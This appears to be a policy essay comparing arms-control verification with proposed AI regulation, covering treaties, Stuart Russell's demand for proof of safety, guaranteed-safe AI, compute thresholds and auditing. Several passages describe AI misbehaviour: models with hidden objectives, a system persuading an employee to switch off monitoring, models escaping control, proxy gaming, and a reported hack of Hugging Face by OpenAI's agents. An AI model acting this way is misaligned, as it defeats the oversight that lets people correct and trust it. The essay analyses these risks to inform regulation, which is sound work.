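Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, while *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) emphasises changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known centres. Both explanations are probably right, because better satellite photographs help only if the two kinds of rocket look different.

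The Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze the number of silos for intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. It also capped launch tubes on submarines. Each side was to verify compliance through "national technical means", meaning its own satellites and sensors, without entering the other's territory. The freeze mattered because the Soviet Union had gone from around 1,000 to around 1,500 intercontinental missiles during the talks, according to FAS's *SALT 1*.

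But the agreement did not limit warheads, and Article IV, quoted in *1972 SALT I* (1972), allowed "modernization and replacement" of missiles. Both countries were developing MIRVs, sets of warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that half of America's land-based missiles would carry three warheads each by 1975. If the rest carried one, the total would be

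$$527 \times 3 + 527 \times 1 = 2{,}108$$

The United States could therefore double its land-based warheads without adding a silo. Later Soviet missiles carried four, six or ten warheads, according to Edward Rowny, an American general who took part in the next round of talks. Common estimates that include submarines and bombers put the American strategic arsenal at roughly 6,000 warheads in 1972 and more than 9,000 by the end of the decade. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 2,500 to more than 5,000.

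Warheads were hard to count, and that difficulty also suited people who did not want a limit. Potter (1977) describes a common assumption that nobody could confirm the removal of MIRVs without examining a missile at close range with a radiation detector. But American leaders also wanted the weapons. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history from the Wilson Center, concludes that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would build its own. In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought through the implications "more thoughtfully". Arms Control Wonk (2016), a specialist blog, responds that every key participant knew warhead numbers would rise steeply.

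SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, later partly solved this problem. It counted every missile of a type that had been tested with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) as carrying them. Each side could observe the other's test flights, so neither had to look inside missiles in their silos. The drawback was that some missiles with only one warhead were counted as carrying several.

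### Banning a whole class of missile

Satellites could not reliably count the missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because the missiles travelled on trucks and could move at night. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit American factories.

The two countries settled on narrower inspections and a complete ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A ban is easier to police than a ceiling in one respect, because finding a single missile proves a breach. An inspector who finds one missile in a country that is allowed 100 learns very little. But Coe and Vaynman point out that a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none. That was less of a problem here, because both superpowers kept thousands of other nuclear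 weapons.

One Soviet factory that had made the banned SS-20 also made the SS-25, which was still legal and looked similar. American engineers devised a scanner for the factory gate that could tell the two apart by measuring part of the missile inside its container, without revealing the SS-25's other technical details. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections, partly to hide their own disorganisation.

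Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846 by 1991, in front of each other's inspectors. The inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, saying the missile's range was below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. A single missile could prove a breach only if both sides agreed on what kind of missile it was. The United States left the treaty in 2019. The treaty still removed a class of weapons from Europe for decades, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits it with stabilising competition between East and West.

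### Germs and chemicals

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 set much stricter limits than SALT I but did much less to check compliance. It bans making or keeping microbes and toxins in types or quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, so whether its owner has broken the ban can depend on what the owner intends. The convention created no inspectorate, but a country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

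The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Estimates of the programme's peak workforce run to about 60,000 people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western intelligence agencies had suspicions but did not grasp the programme's scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

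Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected a draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, also defines weapons partly by their purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals, limits on quantities and an international inspectorate. A country may keep no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, and only for permitted purposes such as medical research. Members must declare their stocks and relevant factories. By 2023, when the work ended, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents.

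Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. The host country may protect unrelated secrets during the inspection. Chemical companies, which had trade secrets, pressed for limits on inspections during the negotiations.

The inspectors were much better at checking what countries declared than at finding what they concealed. In 2017 they confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile, nearly 40,000 tonnes. The next year, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union that Russia had not declared. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

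### Telling military from civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe explain such differences with two properties of a technology, and they rated 24 technologies on both. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might see.

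| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on spying or restricted visits |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel and chemical weapons: some agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites and biotechnology: almost no agreements |

The paper calls the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". The only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the paper describes as flawed because nobody could verify it. Attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons are more typical. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 without reaching an agreement. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, so American officials thought inspections necessary, but they were unwilling to let Soviet inspectors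 see American satellites.

The categories fit the record well, but Vaynman and Volpe also used their own judgment to rate each technology. They acknowledge that politics affects agreements too, as the American decision to keep MIRVs showed.

### Does counting only move the competition elsewhere?

Negotiators might conclude that they should limit only what they can count. Rivals signed and mostly kept treaties that followed this approach. Coe and Vaynman describe an earlier success, the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which limited battleships because spies could easily see them being built. The great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade but kept competing in aircraft and ground forces.

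Whether such substitution defeats a treaty depends on what replaces the limited weapon. Moving nuclear tests underground spared people a lot of radioactive fallout, even though weapons development continued. Moving competition from missiles to warheads was much worse. SALT I kept the number of silos stable, but extra warheads made each silo more dangerous and a more attractive target. An attacker with one warhead per missile needs at least one missile for each enemy silo, but with three warheads per missile, an attacker with as many missiles as its enemy could target every silo using only a third of them. Kissinger himself later explained in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that multiple warheads gave an advantage to whichever side struck first.

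Before governments agree to limit the things they can count, they should therefore ask what a competitor would build instead. For example, a limit on the computing power used to train AI models would increase the reward for finding more efficient training methods. The MIRI draft would ban research on such methods to try to prevent their discovery.

### Can a ban work if nobody can check it?

Defenders of the Biological Weapons Convention say that it made biological weapons illegitimate. No government now openly claims a right to have them, and because of the ban, Yeltsin was admitting a violation of international law, not just revealing a military secret. A ban can also give insiders a reason to speak out and other governments grounds to demand answers. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, one country's cheating doesn't necessarily make a treaty useless, since the treaty may still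 restrain dozens of others.

The history of nuclear testing offers some evidence that a norm can work without binding law. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, because nine countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Yet the Arms Control Association's tally lists only ten tests between the treaty's signing and October 2025, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea. But the treaty has a worldwide monitoring network, so this record does not show that a norm can work without detection.

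The Soviet programme is strong evidence against relying on a norm alone. The convention may even have helped the Soviet Union by leading other countries to stop their programmes while the Soviet one continued. The United States could tolerate this risk because it had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It therefore gave up little by trusting an unverifiable promise. An unverifiable ban on advanced AI would require much more trust, because a country that cheated might gain a decisive military or economic lead over those that complied.

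### What carries over to AI

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. Military systems will probably look like civilian ones unless inspectors can examine their inner workings, and governments will fear that such access would expose other military and commercial systems. The security problem could be worse than it was for missiles, because an inspector could take the model itself by copying its weights.

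A treaty can sometimes avoid having to distinguish military from civilian uses by restricting both. The 1963 test ban also prohibited peaceful nuclear explosions, and the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* quotes an official as saying that telling them apart from weapon tests would have required additional controls. The proposed limits on training computation similarly apply whatever the model is for. Countries would give up much more under these limits, because they have far more use for capable models than they ever had for peaceful nuclear explosions.

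The INF scanner is another precedent, because it let inspectors check one fact about a missile without revealing the rest of the design. Baker and colleagues want similarly confidential ways to check models, data and code. These could work for verifying how much computation a training run used, for example. Verifying a claim about a model's goals would take more than confidentiality, because nobody yet knows what to measure.

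A treaty could also apply SALT II's rule about tested missiles to AI capabilities. Once any version of a model had shown that it could help build a biological weapon, for example, the treaty could treat every closely related version as able to do so. But the rule depends on someone having seen the capability, so it would offer no protection against a hidden objective that no one had seen a model act on.

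A treaty could make refusing an inspection a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues mention this option, as well as the nuclear non-proliferation practice of presuming that a country that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules. Iraq shows the danger of that presumption. A government might turn inspectors away from a data centre to hide a banned training run, or to protect military secrets held in the same building. If refusal is itself a breach, other countries can respond without guessing the reason.

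Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments may do better to restrict harmful behaviour than to limit what countries can develop or possess. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which other countries had some chance of seeing. Vaynman and Volpe admit that governments could then respond only after the damage was done, a risk they think may be tolerable for many new technologies. That risk would be much harder to accept for a model that could escape human control, because a response after it escaped might not work.

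## Should the law demand proof that no one can yet give?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, thinks the developer of a sufficiently powerful AI system should have to show that it is safe before releasing it. If no developer can do that yet, he thinks nobody should release such a system. Arms control negotiators who could not verify a limit usually dropped it or counted something else instead, and Russell does not want regulators of advanced AI to do either.

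### Why the developer should carry the burden

Russell restated this view in The Guardian in September 2026, in reply to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the growth of models' capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Russell objected that safety requirements shouldn't depend on how much time a slowdown happens to provide, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report whose title means "Don't slow down, certify". He argued that a new aircraft enters service only once it has passed its tests and a government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. The alternative, he wrote, is like Boeing launching a new plane every year and hoping there will be time to finish the tests.

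He would accept an annual risk of about one in 100 million of losing control of superintelligent systems. He says some AI executives put the risk at one in ten or one in five. Even one in ten, spread over a decade, is about 1 per cent a year, or a million times his limit. He compares this with nuclear power, where society accepts a one-in-a-million annual risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear, Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*.

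AI companies answer that they should not face any limit on risk because they don't know how to comply with one. Stellar Moments, an unofficial summary of a question session with Russell, reports his reply that this argument "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power". His reply is a good one, because ignorance of a product's dangers is a poor reason to let a company sell it.

The comparison with aircraft supports Russell's view of who should bear the burden of proof better than it supports the level of proof he demands. Aviation authorities certify flight software without proof that it meets their target, and testing could not establish Russell's figure either. By the $3/n$ rule, that would take 300 million years of operation without a failure. Running many copies of a model would not help much, since they would share the same flaws. Showing that a system meets Russell's figure would therefore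 require some other kind of evidence.

### How a guarantee would work

The most obvious kind of proof to demand is mathematical. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that anyone who wants to be sure an AI system never escapes or invents bioweapons must write those requirements down and "never run versions that don't provably obey them". They compare this to the approval of new drugs, except that enforcement would be automatic, because powerful chips would not run any program that lacked a proof.

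*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers of AI systems above some threshold of risk or capability should have to demonstrate that those systems are safe. The guarantee it describes has three parts. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs. A verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

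A machine that makes DNA to order shows how much depends on the specification.

| Part | "Never make a sequence on this list" | "Never make anything that could harm people" |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The list, and a rule for what counts as a match | A formal definition of harm |
| World model | Hardly any | How every possible sequence could affect the human body, and what buyers might do with it |
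| Verifier | Checks a proof about the matching program | Checks a proof that relies on all of that biology |

Engineers could probably build the machine in the middle column now. It might still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

The verifier can check each output of an AI system before it takes effect, so nobody has to understand the network that produced it or trust whoever wrote the proof. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker only 300 lines long. A deceptive model can't get a false theorem past a correct checker. Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept a weaker guarantee than proof of perfect behaviour, such as a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

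The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and they give a simple formula for this. Suppose that the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and that a proof covers $n$ steps. The chance that the system really meets its specification throughout is then at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A system that acts once a minute takes about 526,000 steps a year. If its world model errs once in a million steps, which would be exceptionally accurate for a model of anything involving people, the guarantee for a year is only 59 per cent. Meeting Russell's limit would require an error rate of about two in 100 trillion. Most wrong predictions would do no harm, so the actual risk could be far lower than these figures suggest, but the proof would not show that.

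### The world model and the specification

Most critics of guaranteed safety accept the mathematics but doubt that anyone can supply these two inputs. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay criticizing these proposals, points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that a prover would also need accurate data about the starting conditions. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic estimates that one such proposal would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

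Dalrymple and colleagues reply, fairly, that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to guard against them. This is less convincing, because a proof of safety has to cover every plan, which requires a better model than an attacker needs to make one plan work.

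Writing the specification may be harder still. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life. A rule that a chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful would avoid this difficulty, but inspectors would then have to find out what the chatbot believes, and they already have that problem with hidden objectives. A measurable stand-in for harm may work in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system looks for ways to satisfy the measure without avoiding harm. A specification can also be too strict for any useful system to meet. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, call a system safe only if it never makes a false claim, and find that a system that is safe and trusted by their definitions cannot always match human ability.

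In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argues that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, instead of trying to verify whatever they have already built. He and Tegmark expect the systems people finally deploy will mostly not be neural networks. Designing for verification would suit locks, power grids and DNA machines. Hatfield-Dodds also likes verified tools, but he thinks they can't replace work on the safety of general-purpose AI, partly because companies that gave up such AI would lose to those that didn't. A law could deal with that problem among the companies it binds, but not among their foreign rivals.

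### Proofs became cheap in 2026

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro called writing the code and writing the proof "the two really hard steps". Both had always been slow. The proof for seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, took roughly 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make such work vastly cheaper, and this happened during 2026. Galois, a company that specialises in verifying software, describes in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* how AI systems helped to solve long-standing mathematical problems and turned prize-winning proofs into a form a computer can check, filling the gaps as they went.

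The advocates of proof were right about what many people thought was the least realistic part of their proposal. But a prover needs a statement to prove, and nobody has expressed "this model has no hidden objective" as one. A developer could prove flawlessly that its system never sends the command that switches off monitoring, and the system could still persuade an employee to send it. Tegmark and Omohundro always meant to leave the specification to people, with AI helping them notice omissions. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, likewise wants a verifier to check the answer and a human to check the question, and suspects that people can't hand over the job of deciding what to ask.

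AI may still help with that part. It could translate a formal specification into plain English, or find cases where two drafts give different results, so that people can choose between them. Kleppmann thinks the risk of losing something in translation is manageable. He is probably right about ordinary software, since programmers can usually recognise what they wanted. But people have much less practice at recognising a complete list of the ways a superintelligent system could do harm.

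### When Congress demanded a car that did not exist

A legislature can require a technology before it exists. A technology-forcing law sets a standard that no existing technology can meet, so that industry has to invent one that can. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) calls the Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the best-known American example. The Act required car emissions to fall by about 90 per cent. Environmental Protection's *Converting the masses* (1999) lists the limits as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile by 1975, and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides by 1976.

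In 1972 Earnest Starkman, a vice president of General Motors, told Congress that having to fit catalytic converters to all the company's 1975 models could conceivably cause "complete stoppage of the entire production" (Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*). General Motors put converters on most of its 1975 cars, and production continued. Lead ruins a converter's catalyst, so in 1974 the government introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol for cars with converters (*Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*). According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, today's cars are 99 per cent cleaner than those of 1970.

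Officials and legislators repeatedly postponed the deadlines, so the full hydrocarbon limit did not apply until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981. Congress also loosened the limit for nitrogen oxides in 1977. The law forced companies to finish and sell a device whose principle they already understood, since the inventor Eugene Houdry had patented a converter for cars in the 1950s.

### When Congress demanded zero

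The Delaney Clause of 1958 worked out differently. American law already required food additives to be safe. Officials took this to mean a "reasonable certainty of no harm", according to *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (*Regulation*, 1985). The clause added that no additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals, however small the dose.

In 1958 chemists could detect only fairly large traces, so "none" in practice meant none that they could find. Later instruments could routinely find a few parts per billion, according to UC Davis' *Scrapping Delaney is good policy, toxicologist says*. The legal scholar Merrill saw that each improvement in chemistry brought more substances under the clause, including traces that had migrated from packaging. More food therefore became potentially illegal even though it was no more dangerous than before.

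Regulators tried to exempt negligible risks from the clause, but in 1992 a federal court ruled that they couldn't (LexPlug's *Les v. Reilly*). The case concerned four pesticides whose residues became concentrated when manufacturers turned crops into foods such as raisins and oils. The clause did not apply to the same residues on raw food, where officials used a more lenient standard. FoodReview cites a National Academy of Sciences estimate that strict enforcement would have removed only about 55 per cent of the cancer risk from pesticides in the diet. Strict enforcement could also block a new pesticide that was safer than the one farmers were already using.

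Congress removed pesticides from the clause in 1996, without a dissenting vote, but left it in force for food and colour additives (MacArthur (1996), in *Food Quality Protection Act limits Delaney Clause*). In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used the clause to ban the dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats through a process that the agency said does not occur in humans. An absolute ban is easier to accept when manufacturers can replace the product, as they can with a food colouring.

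| | Clean Air Act | Delaney Clause | A ban on hidden objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A fixed number of grams per mile | No cancer-causing additive in any amount | No hidden objective of any kind |
| How officials check | Run the car through a standard test and measure the exhaust | Animal studies and chemical analysis | No reliable method |
| Effect of better instruments | A more accurate reading against the same limit | More substances become illegal | More models come under suspicion |
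| Known way to comply | A catalyst and unleaded petrol | Leave the substance out | None |

A legal demand for proof of alignment sets an absolute target, as the Delaney Clause did, but lacks the usable tests that the clause had. If interpretability tools improve, they will probably reveal many small undisclosed tendencies, such as flattery, and a rule that allowed none would treat them the same as a plan to escape. Russell's limit of one in 100 million avoids that mistake because it is above zero. But AI developers have no instrument that measures this risk, whereas carmakers under the Clean Air Act could measure their exhaust every day and see how far they had to go. The Act is a much better precedent for narrow requirements, such as the DNA machine's list, where engineers can tell whether they are getting closer.

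### What opponents fear

Opponents say that a demand for proof amounts to a halt, and they are right, at least for new frontier models. Russell said something similar in a 2023 World Economic Forum podcast about China's short-lived draft requirement that output be true, which he said would in practice mean withdrawing large language models. For advanced AI, he replies that humanity has the right to stop a technology that becomes unacceptably dangerous, even after investors have spent trillions of dollars on it. Companies can also exaggerate what a rule will stop, as General Motors did in its warning, though General Motors knew of a device that might work. The objection does not make a halt wrong, but legislators who want one should vote for it openly and decide how it would end. Treaty drafters have found that decision just as awkward.

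A government that did not want a halt might keep the rule and accept weak evidence. This is roughly what happened with the Delaney Clause, which regulators mostly declined to enforce to the letter for decades, according to *Modernize the Food Safety Laws* by ACSH, a group that wanted to repeal it. Meadows (1996), an environmentalist unsympathetic to the pesticide industry, thought it was probably just as well that the clause's "clear, brave language" could no longer deceive people about their food. Supporters of formal proof can reply that a computer either accepts a proof or rejects it, so an official could not accept a weak one. But an official would still have to approve the specification, and companies would lobby over that instead. Officials are most likely to approve weak evidence if the law merely requires "proof of safety" and leaves the regulator to define it. California's legislators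 met a milder form of this difficulty with SB 1047.

Even a certificate issued honestly could do harm if it led a hospital or a power company to stop supervising the system. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that operators watch for signs that the world model is wrong and keep a backup system ready to take over. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Bridge engineers also learned much from those collapses, but Russell argues that people may not get to learn from losing control of a superintelligent system.

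The remaining fear is that requiring proof would benefit the leading companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that the company whose chief executive wants to slow the race is currently winning it. He is criticizing Amodei's plan rather than Russell's, and a government certificate would partly meet his concern. Dalrymple and colleagues say that much of the cost of their approach comes at the start, so checking each new system should be cheaper once specifications and methods exist. That would help newcomers if the methods were public. In the meantime, a rule that blocked new models but left current ones on sale would protect today's leaders from competition. Those companies would also have the most money to spend on proofs and the most influence over what had to be proved.

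### Facts, and who bears the risk of error

Several of these disagreements are about facts, even if nobody can settle them soon. People disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, whether researchers can adequately specify harm, and whether a ban would speed up that work, as the Clean Air Act did for catalytic converters, or slow it by depriving researchers of capable models to study. They also disagree about whether foreign developers would overtake companies that had to wait, and how much a certificate would make people less cautious.

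Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose both sides accepted that releasing a certain model carried a one in 1,000 chance of disaster and would otherwise bring cures several years sooner. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and for people in that position, delay itself does harm. Wrongly blocking a safe model harms them, other would-be users and investors, while wrongly allowing a dangerous one harms everybody, including people who never used the model and had no say in its release. Russell thinks that developers must not impose such a risk on the public without showing that it is tiny. Someone who would release the model because the expected benefits are larger could agree with him about every probability, so no proof or test result would settle their argument.

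## What can a rule require while alignment cannot be verified?

A legislator who doesn't want to halt AI development still has to write rules that officials can enforce with the tests they have. Five questions help to show whether a draft can work:

1. What observation would show a breach?
2. Who could make it?
3. What access would that person need?
4. How often would the check give the wrong answer?
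5. What happens if the answer is unclear?

All five questions have answers for a speed limit, and none do for the clause "the developer shall certify that the model has no hidden objectives." A police officer at the roadside can measure a car's speed with a radar gun, the manufacturer states the gun's error, and a driver within that margin is not penalized.

Few drafters of AI rules answer the fourth question, but Dean and Larsen (2026) do. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they propose that companies log all their computing work and publish how much of it goes into making models more capable. They concede that determined cheating would defeat their basic method, but estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

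### Why 10^26 misses many leading models

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). But Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

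A difference in accounting doesn't explain this. The definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's figure includes them too. In California, a developer therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases one of these models. The developer is still covered if any of its models has crossed the line, and one reply to the post suggests that Anthropic's largest models probably have.

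The main cause is better training methods. If they cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of $g$ each year, then a capability that took 10^26 operations when a law passed will take, after $t$ years,

$$\frac{10^{26}}{g^{t}}$$

The MIRI treaty was drafted using an estimate of three for $g$. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about six. After two years, the figure would be 1.1 × 10^25 if $g$ is three and 2.8 × 10^24 if it is six. Lowering the threshold to the EU's 10^25 would offset about 25 months of progress at the lower rate, but only 15 at the higher.

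As developers buy more chips, more models cross any fixed compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, concludes that regulators will have to either oversee a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

So there are good arguments for both raising and lowering the threshold, depending on the law's purpose. A legislator who wants to watch a handful of leading developers should raise it as computing power grows. One who thinks a certain level of capability is dangerous, whoever reaches it, should lower it as methods improve. Kumar and Manning also consider a relative threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run so far. They expect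 it to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. It would suit the first legislator but not the second, because the law would stop covering a model once someone trained another with more than ten times the computing power, even though the first model would be no less dangerous.

### Other ways to draw the line

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training begins. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to his figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to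 o3's 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might bring its own alignment risks. Similarly, when a treaty counted missile silos, the superpowers put more warheads in each one.

A law can also apply to companies based on their revenue or spending, which officials can check from audited accounts. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes duties for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales, which California's definition of a large developer misses because its financial test includes only revenue.

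David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower compute threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his claim that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the computation used for leading models and would burden smaller developers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his earlier warning that a draft bill by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The money test in the June framework would exempt a small company, so his objection is stronger against a bill that drops or weakens that test. Kaplan's disclosure also suggests that 10^25 is closer to the frontier than Sacks thinks. But Anthropic is not a neutral judge of where to set the threshold, since it could bear the costs more easily than a smaller rival.

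A threshold set in dollars has the same weakness as a fixed compute threshold. The think tank CNAS once forecast that the cost of training a model of a given ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. If that happened, a company far below a $1 billion threshold could build models that only the largest companies can build today.

A capability trigger is tied more closely to the danger. For example, a law could impose stricter security once a model has been shown to break into a well-defended network unaided. This requires a presence claim (that the model has the capability), so one good demonstration is enough. But the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* explains that standard evaluations cap the computing power an AI agent may use on a task, and that raising the cap changes the measured capability. A developer could stay below the trigger by setting a low cap.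 The law should set a minimum amount of computing power for testing each task and count a demonstration by any competent tester, not just the developer's own.

Developers also should not be the ones who decide when a rule's requirements take effect. Anthropic once promised to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold and the company could not be certain the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the promise, partly because an executive thought unilateral commitments made no sense while "competitors are blazing ahead". A statute would at least bind the competitors within its jurisdiction.

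Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators update compute thresholds and combine them with other measures. The best combination now is probably to use a financial threshold and a low compute threshold to decide which companies have basic duties, apply those duties to every model these companies release, and add stricter duties when a model demonstrates a dangerous capability.

### What inspectors can check in the meantime

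Most of the remaining options are rules about conduct. None requires anyone to know a model's goals.

| Rule | What would show a breach | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Missing break-in tests, or a known weakness left open | It stops thieves, but not a model misbehaving in authorised use |
| Incident reports | Logs of an event that the company did not report | The definition leaves out the events that matter |
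| Access for auditors | A refused request or an unjustified redaction | The auditor sees everything and still can't tell |
| Whistleblower protection | Punishment of someone who reported a problem | Nobody inside has noticed the problem |
| Staged release | More users than the current stage allows | The model behaves well until the last stage |
| Liability with insurance | A missing policy, or harm caused by carelessness | The loss is bigger than the cover |

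Stanford HAI favoured incident reports and audits with government oversight in 2023 because they let officials learn about risks without hiring many more staff. Defining an incident is the difficult part. California officials decided that SB 53 did not cover the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Pho reported. Anthropic's framework, published a month before the hack, has almost the same definition and probably would not have covered it either. Both definitions require a model's deception to show "materially increased Catastrophic Risk", and people can argue for months about whether it does.

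A better definition would name an event that appears in a log, such as "a model gains access to a computer system that its developer had no permission to enter". Officials would then have to sort through many unimportant reports, but that is easier than asking a company to decide whether its own accident was nearly a catastrophe. In November the Governor of California published a recommendation to widen incident reporting.

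Guaranteeing evaluators access to a company's information may not let the public check their reasoning, even when the company cooperates. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw much internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and what kinds of evidence they affected, but readers still couldn't check the reasoning.

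Anthropic's framework would give evaluators the unredacted risk report, the most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. They would then publish a review and say whether the redactions were appropriate. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. That would improve on the Illinois audits, where the developer picks its auditor. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. But this plan could change, as the company's promise to stop training did, which is a reason to put the access into law.

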